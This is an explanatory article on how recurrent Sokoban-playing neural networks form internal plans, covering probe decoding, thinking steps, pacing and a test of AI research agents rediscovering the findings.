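# Plan representations in recurrent Sokoban agents, on and off the agent's own path

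## Sokoban, recurrent agents and the boards they see

Sokoban is a puzzle video game in which a player pushes boxes around a warehouse until every box is on a marked square. Researchers use it to study whether a neural network can learn to plan without having planning built in. Much of the evidence comes from one family of networks, the Deep Repeating ConvLSTM (DRC), which learns the game by trial and error and carries a large set of internal activations from each move to the next. Simple classifiers can predict from those activations where the player will walk and which way each box will move, often many moves ahead.

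In most of these studies the network was playing its own game, so each board it received resulted from the move it had just chosen. It is less clear how much the plans depend on this. An experimenter can also freeze the board or give the network boards from another player's game, and the plan might then form as usual, lag behind or break down.

### The puzzle and its levels

Hiroyuki Imabayashi created Sokoban (Japanese for "warehouse keeper") in 1981. The board is a grid of walls and floor squares, and the player moves one square up, down, left or right. Moving into a box pushes it one square in the same direction, but if a wall or another box is in the way, neither the player nor the box moves. The player cannot pull boxes. The player wins when every box is on a target.

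Because the player can't pull boxes, a single push can make a level unsolvable. A box in a corner stays there for good. A box against a long straight wall can slide along it but never come off it, so the level is lost unless there is a target along that wall, even though the player can keep pushing. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) calls such positions "trap states". *PACE* (2026), a paper on when an agent should stop to make a fresh decision, contrasts Sokoban with sliding-tile puzzles, where a player can undo any mistake.

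Some traps are easy to find in advance. The solver in *Solvable Sokoban Without a Solver via Diffusion* (2026) runs the game backwards, pulling a box outward from each target. If these pulls never reach a square, no box on that square can get to a target, so the solver discards every push onto it. Deciding whether a whole level has a solution is much harder. Joseph Culberson proved in 1997 that this problem is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the board. The shortest solution can be exponentially long. *PSPACE-Completeness of Sliding-Block Puzzles and Other Problems* extends the proof to boards with no fixed walls.

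Those theorems are about boards of unlimited size, but the boards in this research are small. They come from Boxoban, a collection that Guez, Mirza and colleagues released for training and testing in *boxoban levels* (2018). Each level is a 10 by 10 grid with four boxes and four targets. The outer ring is always wall, which leaves an 8 by 8 area to play on. A conventional search program takes from a few seconds to 15 minutes to find a level's best solution.

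Boxoban has three grades of difficulty. The easy, or unfiltered, set (900,000 training levels, with more for validation and testing) comes straight from a random generator. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, used trained networks to select levels for the medium and hard sets. For the medium set, they trained a small DRC whose memory they reset at every step, and added a new level only if this network failed it ten times. For the hard set, they trained a full-size DRC on a mixture of easy and medium levels until it solved around 85%, then kept 3,332 levels that it failed ten times. The small DRC solved about 95% of the easy levels, so most of them do not require an agent to remember anything from earlier steps.

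### The network

The DRC comes from the same 2019 paper. Most later work uses DRC(3,3), where the numbers give the layers and the passes through them per move. On each step the network does the following:

- An encoder, made of convolutional layers, turns the picture of the board into a stack of feature maps with one cell for each square.
- Three ConvLSTM layers process the result. An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent unit with gates that control what stays in its memory. The convolutional version lays the memory out as a grid and updates each cell from the 3 by 3 patch around it.
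- The same three layers run again, and then once more. Each pass is a tick, so nine layer computations precede every move.
- An output network turns the final activations into a probability for each move and an estimate of the reward still to come.

Each of the three layers carries over an output and a cell state with 32 channels apiece, for a total of 192 numbers for every square of the board. "Hidden state" here means all of these numbers. Activations about a square sit at or near that square's position in the grid. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that some channels are offset from the board by a square or two, and they corrected for this. Information can also travel faster than one patch at a time, because each layer receives a summary of its own activations over the whole board from the previous tick.

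The network learns by reinforcement, so training makes the moves that led to reward more likely. The agent earns 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target. It loses 1 point for taking a box off a target and a fraction of a point for every step. The method is "model-free", meaning that the network is not given the rules and has no component designed to predict the next board.

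Most of the evidence comes from two trained agents. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained one for 250 million steps on an 8 by 8 symbolic board, in which seven indicator values mark what each square contains (*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*). It solves 97.3% of unseen unfiltered levels. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained the other for 2 billion steps on a 10 by 10 image with one coloured pixel per square, and it solves 99.3% (*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*). The path-channel paper analyses this second network.

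In symbols, let $x_t$ be the board at step $t$, $e$ the encoder, and $f$ one tick through the three layers. Then

$$h_{t,0} = h_{t-1}, \qquad h_{t,n} = f(h_{t,n-1},\, e(x_t)) \ \text{ for } n = 1, 2, 3, \qquad h_t = h_{t,3}.$$

The same board goes in at every tick. Folding the three ticks together gives the update rule in its short form:

$$h_t = F(h_{t-1},\, x_t).$$

This formula does not include the last move. Some recurrent agents receive their previous action as an extra input, but the architecture descriptions show that these agents do not. Guez and colleagues define the policy as a function of the boards observed so far. In the agent of Bush and colleagues, the encoder takes only the current board. In the 2024 paper by Taufeeque and colleagues, each layer receives only the recurrent activations, the encoded board, the pooled summary, and a fixed channel that marks the edge of the grid.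 The equations in the 2025 paper have no term for an action either.

Information about a move therefore reaches the network only through the resulting board. This was also true in training, when the agent sampled its moves from the probabilities it had computed. The activations behind those probabilities did not determine which move would be sampled, so the network had to get that information from the next board. (After training, Bush and colleagues had their agent always take the most probable move.) Taufeeque and colleagues traced part of this mechanism in the weights and found that when the player appears on a new square, the network cancels the planned step that led there. If someone else makes the move, the only sign of it is a new board that fits badly with what $h_{t-1}$ already holds.

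### Planning as a claim about behaviour

Guez and colleagues took what they called a behaviourist approach and did not look for plans inside the network. They asked whether the agent had three properties one would expect of a planner: coping with new situations, learning from little data, and doing better with more time to compute.

After a billion training steps, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of unfiltered test levels. Under the same training regime, a large feedforward network solved 96%, and I2A, an agent that rolls out a learned model of the game before it moves, solved 84%. When the training set was reduced to 10,000 levels, DRC(3,3) did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on its training levels, while the smaller DRC(1,1) did 33.5 points worse. After training on levels with four boxes, DRC(3,3) lost only 3.5% of its performance on levels with seven. It also solved about 5% more medium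 levels when the experimenters made it wait before its first move. Guez and colleagues concluded that the network had learned an algorithm for approximate planning.

That was a reasonable reading in 2019, but good play is only indirect evidence of planning. A big enough collection of learned rules of thumb might pass the same tests, which is why Bush and colleagues examined the network's internals. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) add that the original claim never defined "planning" precisely. They define a plan as a sequence of future actions. Finding one in the activations requires a different method from testing how well the agent plays.

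### Probes and macro F1

Bush and colleagues used probes, which are small classifiers that learn to predict some fact from a network's activations. They chose two facts about each square, the direction in which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each label is up, down, left, right or "never", where "never" means not again in this episode. Because the labels depend on what the agent does later, the researcher can't determine them from the board alone, and instead lets the game finish and then labels each square with what happened there.

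Their simplest probe takes the 32 cell-state activations $g$ of one layer at a single square, computes a score $w_k \cdot g$ for each of the five classes $k$, and predicts the class with the highest score. It uses the same 160 weights for every square. The predictions for the whole board form a map of arrows, the decoded plan. In good cases, the arrows join into routes from boxes to targets.

A probe with enough capacity might compute the route itself, in which case its success would reveal little about the network. Keeping the probe small helps, as does comparing it with a baseline probe of the same kind that reads the raw board instead of the activations. Even if the first probe is much more accurate than the baseline, that shows only that the information is present in the activations. Testing whether the network uses it requires editing the activations and observing what the agent does.

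Scoring needs some care too, because on most boards the agent will never push a box off most of the squares. A probe that always answered "never" would be right nearly everywhere and useless. The usual remedy is the F1 score. For a class $k$, precision $P_k$ is the share of the probe's $k$ answers that are correct, recall $R_k$ is the share of true $k$ squares that it finds, and

$$F_{1,k} = \frac{2 P_k R_k}{P_k + R_k}, \qquad \text{macro } F_1 = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k} F_{1,k}.$$

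Macro F1 gives each of the four rare directions as much weight as the common "never". For example, the raw-board baseline for box pushes has an F1 of 0.96 on "never", 0.31 on "right" and zero on the other three directions (it presumably predicts "right" wherever a box is still off target). Its macro F1 is therefore about 0.25.

### One board, many histories

Sokoban hides nothing. The current board contains everything that bears on the best next move, and a perfect player would not care how the boxes got where they are. The DRC, however, does not work from the current board alone. Writing out the update rule from the start of a level gives

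$$h_t = F(\ldots F(F(h_{\text{start}},\, x_0),\, x_1) \ldots,\, x_t),$$

so the hidden state depends on every board since the level began. Suppose that in one game the player pushes box A and then box B, and in another game B and then A, and that both games end with everything on the same squares. The two final boards are identical. Nothing in the form of $F$ makes the two hidden states identical, and a probe could decode a different plan from each. The weights may well pull them together, since the same board now goes in at every tick, but whether they do, and how fast, is a matter for experiment.

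The agent sometimes starts a level by walking in a small loop without touching a box. When it returns to the starting board, the decoded plan has on average grown and improved. The activations it carries from step to step also affect how well it plays. Taufeeque and colleagues removed all information older than the previous board from the 59 channels that hold planned routes, and the solve rate on medium levels fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%.

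The kind of history the network gets depends on what determines the next board. $T$ denotes the rules of the game, and $a_t$ denotes the move the agent chooses.

- **Own path:** $x_{t+1} = T(x_t, a_t)$. The game executes the agent's move. This is ordinary play, which machine-learning papers call on-policy.
- **Held board:** $x_{t+1} = x_t$, whatever the agent chooses. The 2024 paper by Taufeeque and colleagues defines a thinking step in this way.
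- **Divergent replay:** $x_{t+1} = T(x_t, b_t)$, where the moves $b_t$ come from a recording and differ from $a_t$ on at least some steps.

A held board and a divergent replay are both prescribed inputs, meaning that the experimenter fixes the boards and the agent's choices have no effect on them. If the experimenter records one of the agent's own games and plays the boards back from the same starting state, the update rule $F$ produces exactly the same hidden states as in the live game, although the agent now controls nothing. Plan formation therefore cannot depend on who made the moves in itself, but it can depend on whether the incoming boards fit the plan carried in the hidden state.

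The distinction between the agent's own path and prescribed input is less sharp for the network than for the experimenter. An agent that walks into a wall gets the same board again, so the network can't distinguish a thinking step from a bump. Random sampling in training gave every legal move some chance, including moves that the agent rated poorly. The training algorithm also collects games with a slightly outdated copy of the network, so the current version learns from boards that the older one produced. A DRC has therefore been trained on occasional odd moves, but probably not on long runs of moves by a player with different habits.

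Scoring the probe is also ambiguous in a divergent replay. On the agent's own path, the probe's labels come from the rest of the game. In a divergent replay, they could come from either the remaining moves in the recording or the moves the agent would make if the experimenter handed back control, and a decoded plan could match one set but not the other.

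## What probes read while the agent plays freely

While the agent plays its own game, there is only one set of remaining moves to compare a decoded plan with. Bush and colleagues used this setting to measure how much of the rest of a game they could read from the hidden state on ordinary levels, and Taufeeque and colleagues did the same on hard ones. In both cases, a linear probe recovered most of the boxes' routes and somewhat less of the player's.

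### Two labels for every square

In Bush and colleagues' paper, Agent Approach Direction (the "walking label" below) labels the agent's next step onto a square, and Box Push Direction (the "push label") labels the next push of a box off it. One sentence in the paper describes the walking label by the side the agent comes from, but the arrows in the pictures show the direction of movement, so "right" means that the agent moves right as it enters the square.

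Suppose, for example, that a corridor has five squares, numbered 1 to 5 from the left. The player is on square 1, a box is on square 3, and the target is square 5. The agent wins with three moves to the right. The first takes it to square 2, the second takes it to square 3 and pushes the box to square 4, and the third takes it to square 4 and pushes the box onto the target. The table gives the labels of squares 1 to 5 in order, with a dot for "never".

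| Moment | Player on | Box on | Walking labels | Push labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 3 | · → → → · | · · → → · |
| After move 1 | 2 | 3 | · · → → · | · · → → · |
| After move 2 | 3 | 4 | · · · → · | · · · → · |
| After move 3 | 4 | 5 | · · · · · | · · · · · |

Each time the agent steps onto a square, that square's walking label changes to describe the next visit. Here there is no next visit, so the label becomes "never". Suppose instead that the level has a second box to the left, and the agent walks back along the corridor after the third move. Square 2 then changes from "right" to "left" when the agent first steps onto it, and square 3 does the same one move later. Square 1 has the label "left" from the start. The push labels in the corridor stay as they were, because no box comes back.

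A square's walking label therefore covers only the agent's next crossing, even if the agent will cross that square four times. The labels also describe what the agent does, even when that is a mistake. If the agent is about to push a box into a corner and lose the level, the correct push label points into the corner.

Because the labels come from the rest of the agent's own episode, their formal definition includes more than the current board. Bush and colleagues define the label of square $(i,j)$ at step $t$ as

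$$c = C\big(x_t,\ (i,j),\ (x_0, \ldots, x_{t-1}),\ \theta\big),$$

where $x_t$ is the current board, $x_0, \ldots, x_{t-1}$ are the earlier boards and $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. The earlier boards matter because they shape the hidden state. Two games that arrive at the same board can therefore have different labels from there on, and so can two networks with different weights that have seen the same boards.

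The trained agent does not sample its moves, and Sokoban has no randomness, so the weights and the boards so far determine every later move, apart from a small random variation in the time limit. Running the network to the end of the level would therefore give the exact labels, which the probe has to predict from the activations at a single step.

### Scores on ordinary levels

Bush and colleagues ran their agent on 3,000 levels from the unfiltered training set, labelled every square at every step, and fitted the probes to these roughly 106,600 steps of play. They tested the probes on another 25,700 steps from 1,000 unfiltered validation levels. Each probe reads the cell state of one layer after the third tick. The 1x1 probe reads a single square and has 160 weights. The 3x3 probe also reads the eight surrounding squares and has 1,440 weights. The baseline probes read the same areas of the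 raw board.

Averaging their published F1 scores over the five classes gives these macro F1 values:

| Label and probe | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Raw board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, 1x1 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Walking, 3x3 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Push, 1x1 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Push, 3x3 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

Bush and colleagues fitted every probe five times from different random starting weights, and the scores hardly moved.

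The 1x1 baseline is weak because its input shows only whether a square holds a box, a wall or the player, which is not enough to tell which way a box will go. Adding the surrounding squares roughly doubles its score, while the probes on the activations gain between 0.02 and 0.08. Bush and colleagues conclude that the network keeps its information about a square at the matching position in the grid. Probes that read 5x5 and 7x7 areas gave the same pattern. The activation probes may gain slightly because neighbouring squares on a route often have the same label, so a wider probe can infer a direction that is only weakly represented at the square itself. A wider probe may also pick up activations that sit one square off.

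Even the wider baselines are linear, so they can't trace a route around walls. A large enough network given the whole board could presumably predict many of the labels, since the DRC is itself a network that takes the board as input. The comparison does rule out the possibility that the probe finds the routes itself.

A macro F1 of 0.93 still leaves errors. In layer 2, about one in twelve of the 1x1 probe's push arrows is wrong, and so is nearly one in five of its walking arrows. If errors fell independently, a push route of eight squares would be entirely correct only about half the time ($0.92^8 \approx 0.51$). The errors probably cluster, which would leave more routes intact, but F1 doesn't measure this because it scores each square separately. A plan with one gap in every route could get the same score as a plan with one whole route missing. Bush and colleagues rely on pictures to show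 the shape of whole plans. In these, the arrows usually join into connected paths from boxes to targets, though a necessary arrow is sometimes missing.

Probes can read both labels from all three layers, with small differences between layers. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network refines one plan from layer to layer, rather than each layer having a separate function.

They also traced how the labels became readable during training. They saved a copy of the network every million steps for the first 50 million, and fitted new probes to each copy using labels from its own games. This was necessary because the copies play differently, so a label from one copy's game doesn't describe another's. Most of the improvement in probe scores came early, and the scores at 50 million steps were still somewhat below those of the finished network, which had trained for 250 million.

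### A map without a timetable

Bush and colleagues tried several other labels. One variant drops the directions and records only whether the agent will step onto a square again, or push a box off it again. This is easier to predict, but the scores rose only mildly, so the network evidently holds directions as well as a list of squares to visit.

Another variant reverses the timing, labelling each square with the direction in which the agent will next *leave* it and the direction in which a box will next *arrive* on it. The 1x1 probes did moderately worse on the agent's leaving direction than on its approach direction, and slightly worse on box arrivals than on box departures. Bush and colleagues expected this because the agent pushes a box off a square by stepping onto that square in the same direction, so the two original labels describe the same event on the same square. This is why squares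 3 and 4 of the corridor have the same arrow in both columns.

Bush and colleagues also tested for a more obvious kind of plan, a list of moves such as left, left, up, right. They fitted probes to predict the agent's move at each step from 1 to 10 steps ahead. Each probe reads the entire cell state of a layer and has 10,240 weights, 64 times as many as a 1x1 probe. The probes only slightly outperformed a baseline trained on the raw board. Bush and colleagues take this as evidence against a stored list of moves, though it only counts against a list that a linear probe can read.

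The decoded plan thus resembles a map of routes with no times on it. At any moment there may be arrows leading to three different boxes, and the map alone does not settle which of them the agent will follow first. The formal definition that Taufeeque and colleagues give in their 2024 paper allows for this. In their notation, a simple model $m$ should recover a future move $a_k$ from the present activations $z_t$ together with the future situation $s_k$ in which the agent makes that move:

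$$a_k \approx m(z_t, s_k).$$

The model only has to give the right direction for $s_k$, not predict when the agent will get there.

Probes can still recover some information about the order. Taufeeque and colleagues fitted one probe to mark the box that the agent will move next (F1 74.2%) and another to mark the target that it will fill next (F1 54.3%). The next box is fairly readable and the next target much less so, even though the agent must choose a target before it can put a box on one. Perhaps the route of arrows already implies the target, so the network doesn't need to mark it separately.

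### Hard levels and long horizons

Most unfiltered levels are easy, so a high score on them might come largely from short, obvious routes. Taufeeque and colleagues fitted and tested their main probes on the hard Boxoban levels, where pushing boxes greedily onto targets fails. They left out the first five steps of each game because the plan is still forming then. Leaving out these steps presumably raises the scores, which apply only to plans that have had some time to settle.

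For each square, their probes read all 192 numbers of the hidden state, which is more of the network than Bush and colleagues' probes read. The fitting procedure penalises large weights, so many end up near zero. The F1 score was 86.4% for box directions and 72.3% for the agent's directions.

These figures are lower than the earlier ones, by a few points for boxes and many for walking, but the drop can't be attributed to hard levels because the studies differ in too many other ways. They used different networks. Taufeeque and colleagues label the direction in which the agent next leaves a square, which Bush and colleagues had found harder to read with a 1x1 probe than the direction of approach. They also calculate F1 differently, pooling the yes-or-no judgements for all the classes into one count.

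Both studies nevertheless find that box routes are easier to read than walking routes. One plausible reason is that a level is solved by pushing boxes. The walks in between only get the player to the next box, and the network can work them out later. A player also crosses the same squares repeatedly and in different directions, so walking labels change more often.

The probe scores in the table above come from 1,000 ordinary validation levels. Bush and colleagues designed levels by hand for the experiments in which they edited the activations. Taufeeque and colleagues, who present their work as the stricter test, write that Bush and colleagues evaluated their probes on simple toy levels, which is true of the editing experiments but not of the scores in the table.

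On hard levels, the box probe already gave the right direction 50 steps before the push for at least 90% of box moves. The median solution of an unfiltered training level takes only 30 steps in total. The 90% figure needs to be read with care, because only long games contain a push with 50 steps before it. It also seems to count only pushes that took place. Predicting a push that never happened would then lower the F1 score but not this percentage, which may be why the percentage is higher.

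In their later work on path channels, Taufeeque and colleagues read the directions from individual channels of the hidden state, without probes. This makes it less likely that the plan is an artefact of fitting probes.

### Arrows that grow from both ends

Bush and colleagues decoded the push arrows at successive steps and ticks near the start of a game to see how they changed, because a score for each step shows little about how the network arrives at a plan. In some games, a chain of arrows starts at a box and lengthens towards a target. In others, it starts at the target, with the last push of the route, and lengthens back towards the box. Several chains can grow at once.

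They compare this to bidirectional search, which works from both the start and the goal until the two searches meet. With $b$ choices at each step, finding a route of $d$ steps means examining about $b^d$ possibilities when searching from one end, but about $2b^{d/2}$ when searching from both. The comparison is loose, though, because the DRC extends arrows on a grid and does not keep a list of positions.

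The pictures also show plans changing. In one game, the arrows first follow a direct route that turns out to be blocked, and later a longer one that works. In another, the network reassigns boxes to different targets. Bush and colleagues read these changes as a sign that the network evaluates its plans. They count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does.

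Taufeeque and colleagues saw similar revisions. In one Sokoban level, their probe first showed the fourth box going down and then right, but the agent eventually pushed it another way. They are more reluctant to call this search, because their definition requires the network to generate several complete or partial plans, predict how each would turn out, and select the one with the highest value. A network that keeps a single plan and repairs it wherever it fails would meet the first definition but not theirs.

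To look for the missing comparison, they fitted probes to the network's own estimate of future reward. A probe that read the whole grid explained 97.7% to 99.7% of the variance in this estimate, depending on the layer. Probes that read one square at a time explained 41.0% to 79.2%, and the researchers found no separate values for separate plans in these readings. The whole-grid probe probably just counts the squares that the agent has yet to step on, since every step carries the same penalty and the number of steps left almost determines the reward. They report with low confidence that the network does no explicit search, and failing to find something with a linear probe is indeed weak evidence that it isn't there.

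The evidence that arrows grow from both ends is also weaker than the evidence for the probe scores. Bush and colleagues support it with qualitative examples, which show that such growth occurs but not how often. They also measured plans improving from tick to tick while the board was held still, but those improvements are compatible with growth in either direction.

### A rediscovery by AI research agents

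*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, October 2026) provides a partial check on these findings. It examines whether AI systems can do research without a score to optimise, and one of its tests used the study by Bush and colleagues. Du and Chung gave the systems a trained Sokoban network and the game, and asked whether such a network forms internal plans and how these guide its behaviour. They withheld the Bush paper and switched off internet access.

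The work took place in Station, a simulated research community of six language-model agents. Three ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, two on Claude Opus 4.8 and one on GPT-5.5. The agents chose their own directions, ran experiments and wrote papers for one another over 300 rounds. Du and Chung added a supervising agent that held the others to a chosen direction for at least 60 rounds. They also had the agents stop periodically to assess their work as an outside expert might.

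Before the runs, Du and Chung divided the original paper into 11 findings. A finding counted as recovered only if the final report stated it and backed it with evidence. Over three runs, the agents recovered an average of 75.8%, or 8.33 of the 11. They did best on the four findings about probing, recovering 99.1%. These included the use of a probe limited to a square and its surroundings, and the discovery that the cell state predicts events several steps ahead. The agents recovered 63.9% of the four findings on how plans form and 60.5% of the three on editing the activations.

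Other AI research systems recovered between 6.1% and 19.2% with at least as much experiment time. Du and Chung attribute this partly to unsuitable probing targets that those systems chose early and then built on. A probe can find only what its labels specify, so a researcher who began with the wrong labels could easily have concluded that the network holds no plan.

This was not a fully independent replication. Stephen Chung is an author of both papers, and an author of the original study helped validate the grading by marking six reports without knowing which system had written them. That author agreed with the automatic grader on 64 of 66 judgements. The original paper may also have been in the language models' training data, since it came out in April 2025 and some of the models have later knowledge cutoffs. Du and Chung point out that the weaker systems ran on the same models and recovered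 little. Memory alone therefore does not explain the result, although it could have helped the agents choose their labels. The experiments were new, so the probing results are unlikely to depend on some detail of the original analysis. The experiments did not test whether another network would give the same results.

The agents did not recover the two-directional search, perhaps because the pattern is hard to notice without drawing the arrows tick by tick, or because it is less regular than the published examples suggest. Du and Chung favour the general explanation that the agents struggle with findings that build on earlier ones. The agents' failure is only weak evidence against the pattern, but the claim still lacks the support that the probing results gained.

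### Probes fitted to the agent's own path

None of the 11 findings or the probe scores in this section concerns boards that someone else's moves produced. The researchers tested the probes on new games, but the agent's own moves produced the boards in those games too. A high score therefore does not show how well the probe, or the plan, would hold up on other input.

The probe could output the wrong arrows on a foreign sequence of boards even if the plan were still intact. In the data used to fit the probe, the player was nearly always where the plan had put it. Some activations may respond mainly when a board does not fit the plan. These would hardly have varied in the fitting data, so their weights would be poorly determined. On foreign boards, these activations might become large and add an arbitrary amount to the score $w_k \cdot g$. A researcher who saw the probe do worse would have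 to find out whether the plan or the probe had failed, for instance by fitting a new probe to the foreign boards.

The plan and the labels are also not independent. If the network acts on its plan, the agent's later moves will match that plan, so a poor plan that the agent carries out scores as well as a good one.

The corridor shows why the 50-step result leaves the main question open. After each move, the correct labels are the starting labels with the used arrows removed. A network could compute the plan once at the start and then only erase each arrow as the player passes, or it could recompute the whole plan from every new board. On the agent's own path, both kinds of network would produce the same arrows and the same F1 score, because an old plan stays correct for as long as the agent follows it. They would differ only if a recorded move took the player or a box off the planned route,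 since the first would still have the old plan when the second had computed a new one.

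## Holding the board still: thinking steps and pacing

The simplest way to separate a plan from the agent's own moves is to use thinking steps, in which the game ignores the chosen move and the board stays the same. The decoded arrows keep changing for several of these steps, mostly for the better, so a plan can form before the agent carries it out.

Let $f_{x_0}(h) = f(h, e(x_0))$ be one tick on the first board $x_0$. If an experimenter holds that board for $k$ thinking steps, the hidden state behind the agent's first real move is

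$$h = f_{x_0}^{\,3(k+1)}(h_{\text{start}}),$$

which is the same function applied $3(k+1)$ times. Nothing in the formula marks where one step ends and the next begins, so thinking steps are simply extra ticks. With five of them, the first move comes after 18 ticks instead of 3. This is not very strange input for the network. In ordinary play, consecutive boards differ in only two or three squares, so it is used to long runs of ticks on almost the same picture.

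### Fifteen ticks on one board

Bush and colleagues held the first board still for five steps in 1,000 episodes and then let the agent play. At each of the 15 ticks, they applied the 1x1 probes to the cell state and compared the decoded arrows with what the agent went on to do. Macro F1 rose over these ticks for both the walking and the push labels in all three layers.

While the board is held, the correct labels are the same at all 15 ticks, so any rise in the score has to come from a change in the activations. A similar measurement in free play is less clean because the labels change with every move and there is less left to predict as the game goes on.

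Part of the rise is unsurprising, because the probes would probably score low on the first two ticks in any case. The hidden state starts with no information about the level, and Bush and colleagues had fitted the probes to activations from the third tick of a step. The rise over later ticks is more informative, because by then the network has done all the computation that normally precedes a first move.

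The labels complicate the result too, since they come from the game the agent played *after* waiting. Suppose that at tick 3 the agent plans to push a box left, and would do so if allowed to move, but by tick 15 its plan has changed and it pushes the box right. The arrow at tick 3 then counts as an error, although it correctly predicted what the agent would have done at that moment. The rising score therefore measures how close the plan is to its final form, which is better only if the agent solves more levels with it.

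### Corridors of different lengths

Bush and colleagues built a set of levels in which the obvious first move loses the game. Each level has a corridor with a single entrance, and a box and a target are at the far end. A second target is on the entrance square, a second box is right beside it, and the player starts next to that box. One push puts the near box on the near target and earns a point, but it also blocks the corridor, so the player can never get to the other box. To win, the player has to push the near box out of the way and go in.

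The level has four versions, with corridors of 2, 6, 10 and 14 squares. The longest corridor has to bend to fit on an 8 by 8 board. The trap at the entrance is the same in every version, but the box that makes it a trap is further away when the corridor is longer.

The agent needed more thinking steps for longer corridors. To solve at least half of the levels, it needed no thinking steps when the corridor had 2 squares, one for 6 squares, two for 10 and three for 14. In one sentence Bush and colleagues write "length 4" where their design has 6, presumably by mistake. They also count 80 levels of each length, although eight designs in eight orientations would make 64. Neither discrepancy affects the pattern.

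Each additional thinking step was enough for about four more squares of corridor, which implies that the plan grows by a little over one square per tick. Three layers with 3 by 3 filters could carry a signal up to three squares per tick, so the plan seems to grow more slowly than the architecture allows. The estimate is coarse because there are only four corridor lengths and thinking steps come in whole numbers.

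The decoded walking arrows show how the plan changes during the thinking steps. In five published examples with the longest corridor, the arrows after the third tick lead the player straight into the near box, which is also what the agent does without thinking steps. Over the next steps, a route grows backward from the box at the far end. When it reaches the corridor entrance, the arrows around the near box change, and the new plan pushes that box aside. The agent failed these levels without thinking steps and solved them with five.

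This is better evidence for backward growth than the pictures from free play. If the network detected the trap just from the arrangement of squares at the entrance, the length of the corridor should make no difference. The network may still be slow on long winding corridors for some other reason, such as their rarity in the training levels.

A second set of 200 levels follows the same pattern, except that the player starts one square away from the near box. The agent solved none of these levels without thinking steps and the vast majority with them. This version of the game lets the agent stay where it is, so it could have taken the extra time without help, but it evidently had not learned to do so on these levels.

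### Solve rates on ordinary levels

Waiting usually helps less than it does on levels built around a trap. Guez and colleagues measured their gain of about 5% by running five trained DRC networks on the same 5,000 medium levels, with up to ten idle moves at the start. An agent with an ordinary LSTM, whose memory is not laid out as a grid, did not improve, so extra computation does not help every recurrent network.

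Taufeeque and colleagues got a similar result with their own network. Six thinking steps raised its success rate on medium levels by 4.7 percentage points, and beyond 16 steps the rate dropped slightly. (In their path-channel paper, Taufeeque and colleagues give the same 4.7% for showing the network the first board ten times.)

That gain is the difference between the levels that waiting rescued and the levels that it lost. The breakdown for six thinking steps is as follows, where the return is the total reward for the level:

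| Outcome | Share of levels |
|---|---|
| Solved only with thinking steps | 6.87% |
| Solved only without them | 2.23% |
| Solved both ways, higher return with thinking | 18.98% |
| Solved both ways, same return | 50.16% |
| Solved both ways, lower return with thinking | 5.26% |
| Unsolved both ways | 16.50% |

Waiting changed the outcome on about 9% of levels, and about a quarter of those changes were for the worse. On half of the levels even the return stayed the same, presumably because the plan was already good enough after three ticks.

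The levels that the agent solves only after waiting tend to have long optimal solutions, and acting too quickly on them tends to lead to failure. On levels that it solved only with six thinking steps, the agent without those steps put its first box on a target about four steps too early. *Pacing Outside the Box* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that after thinking, the agent took longer to place the first three boxes on these levels but placed the fourth sooner. In one level, the agent that doesn't wait pushes one box a square to the right, then pushes a second box into a position that blocks a third. After six thinking steps, it places the second box first and leaves room for the others.

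The box probe of Taufeeque and colleagues shows the plan changing over the same steps. The arrows cover more squares, the chains that start at boxes get longer, and more of the arrows match the agent's later pushes. The researchers also found that the number of thinking steps a level needs is only weakly related to the number of positions that A\*, a standard search program, examines before solving it. Some levels that require a long search by A\* need few thinking steps, and the reverse.

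More thinking steps do not always help. In one level from an outside collection, the network succeeded with up to 16 thinking steps and failed with 32 or more. In another, it succeeded only with 128. The failures may occur because holding the board still for very long pushes the activations outside their training range, since the agent seldom saw the same board dozens of times in a row during training. A plan can therefore get worse on a held board too, even though nothing on the board contradicts it.

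### Pacing

An agent can also get extra ticks on its own. Taufeeque and colleagues' agent has no idle move, but it can walk in a circle, or step aside and back, and return to the board it started from. The researchers call this pacing, and define a cycle as any sequence of steps that starts and ends at the same state. In one level, the agent goes back and forth several times before it pushes any box. When given six thinking steps first, it walks directly to the first box and wanders less while solving the level.

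To see what happens to the plan during pacing, the researchers compared steps inside cycles with steps at similar times in levels where the agent was not in a cycle:

| Measurement | In cycles | Outside cycles |
|---|---|---|
| F1 of the box probe at the start | 51.1% | 68.1% |
| Gain in F1 per step | 0.96 points | 0.60 points |
| Growth of the plan per step | 2.03 squares | 1.37 squares |

The agent evidently paces when its plan is poor. On medium validation levels, gains per step were 1.40 points in cycles and 0.84 outside them, a similar ratio. The starting scores in both columns may be a little low, because many cycles begin in the first five steps of a game, which the probe's fitting data did not include.

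Taufeeque and colleagues emphasise that the plan changes 60% faster in cycles. This may be mostly because the plan is worse to begin with and so has more room to improve. At the start of a cycle, its F1 score is 48.9 points short of perfect, against 31.9 points for the comparison steps. Each step then closes about 2.0% of the gap in a cycle and about 1.9% outside one. On this reading, walking in a circle helps only by keeping the agent from pushing a box before the plan is ready.

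### Replacing a walk with a wait

If the agent paces to get more ticks, giving it thinking steps should reduce the pacing. When Taufeeque and colleagues gave the agent six thinking steps at the start of each level, about 75% of the cycles in the first five steps disappeared.

They then looked at cycles anywhere in a game. They recorded 13,702 on the medium validation levels, leaving out cycles that went over the same states as another. Wherever the agent had made a cycle of $N$ steps, they instead held the board still for $N$ steps and then let the agent continue. In 87% of cases the agent did not start a cycle straight after the wait, and in 82% it did not start one during the next $N$ steps. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then spent at least 30 steps going through the same states as it had after the original cycle.

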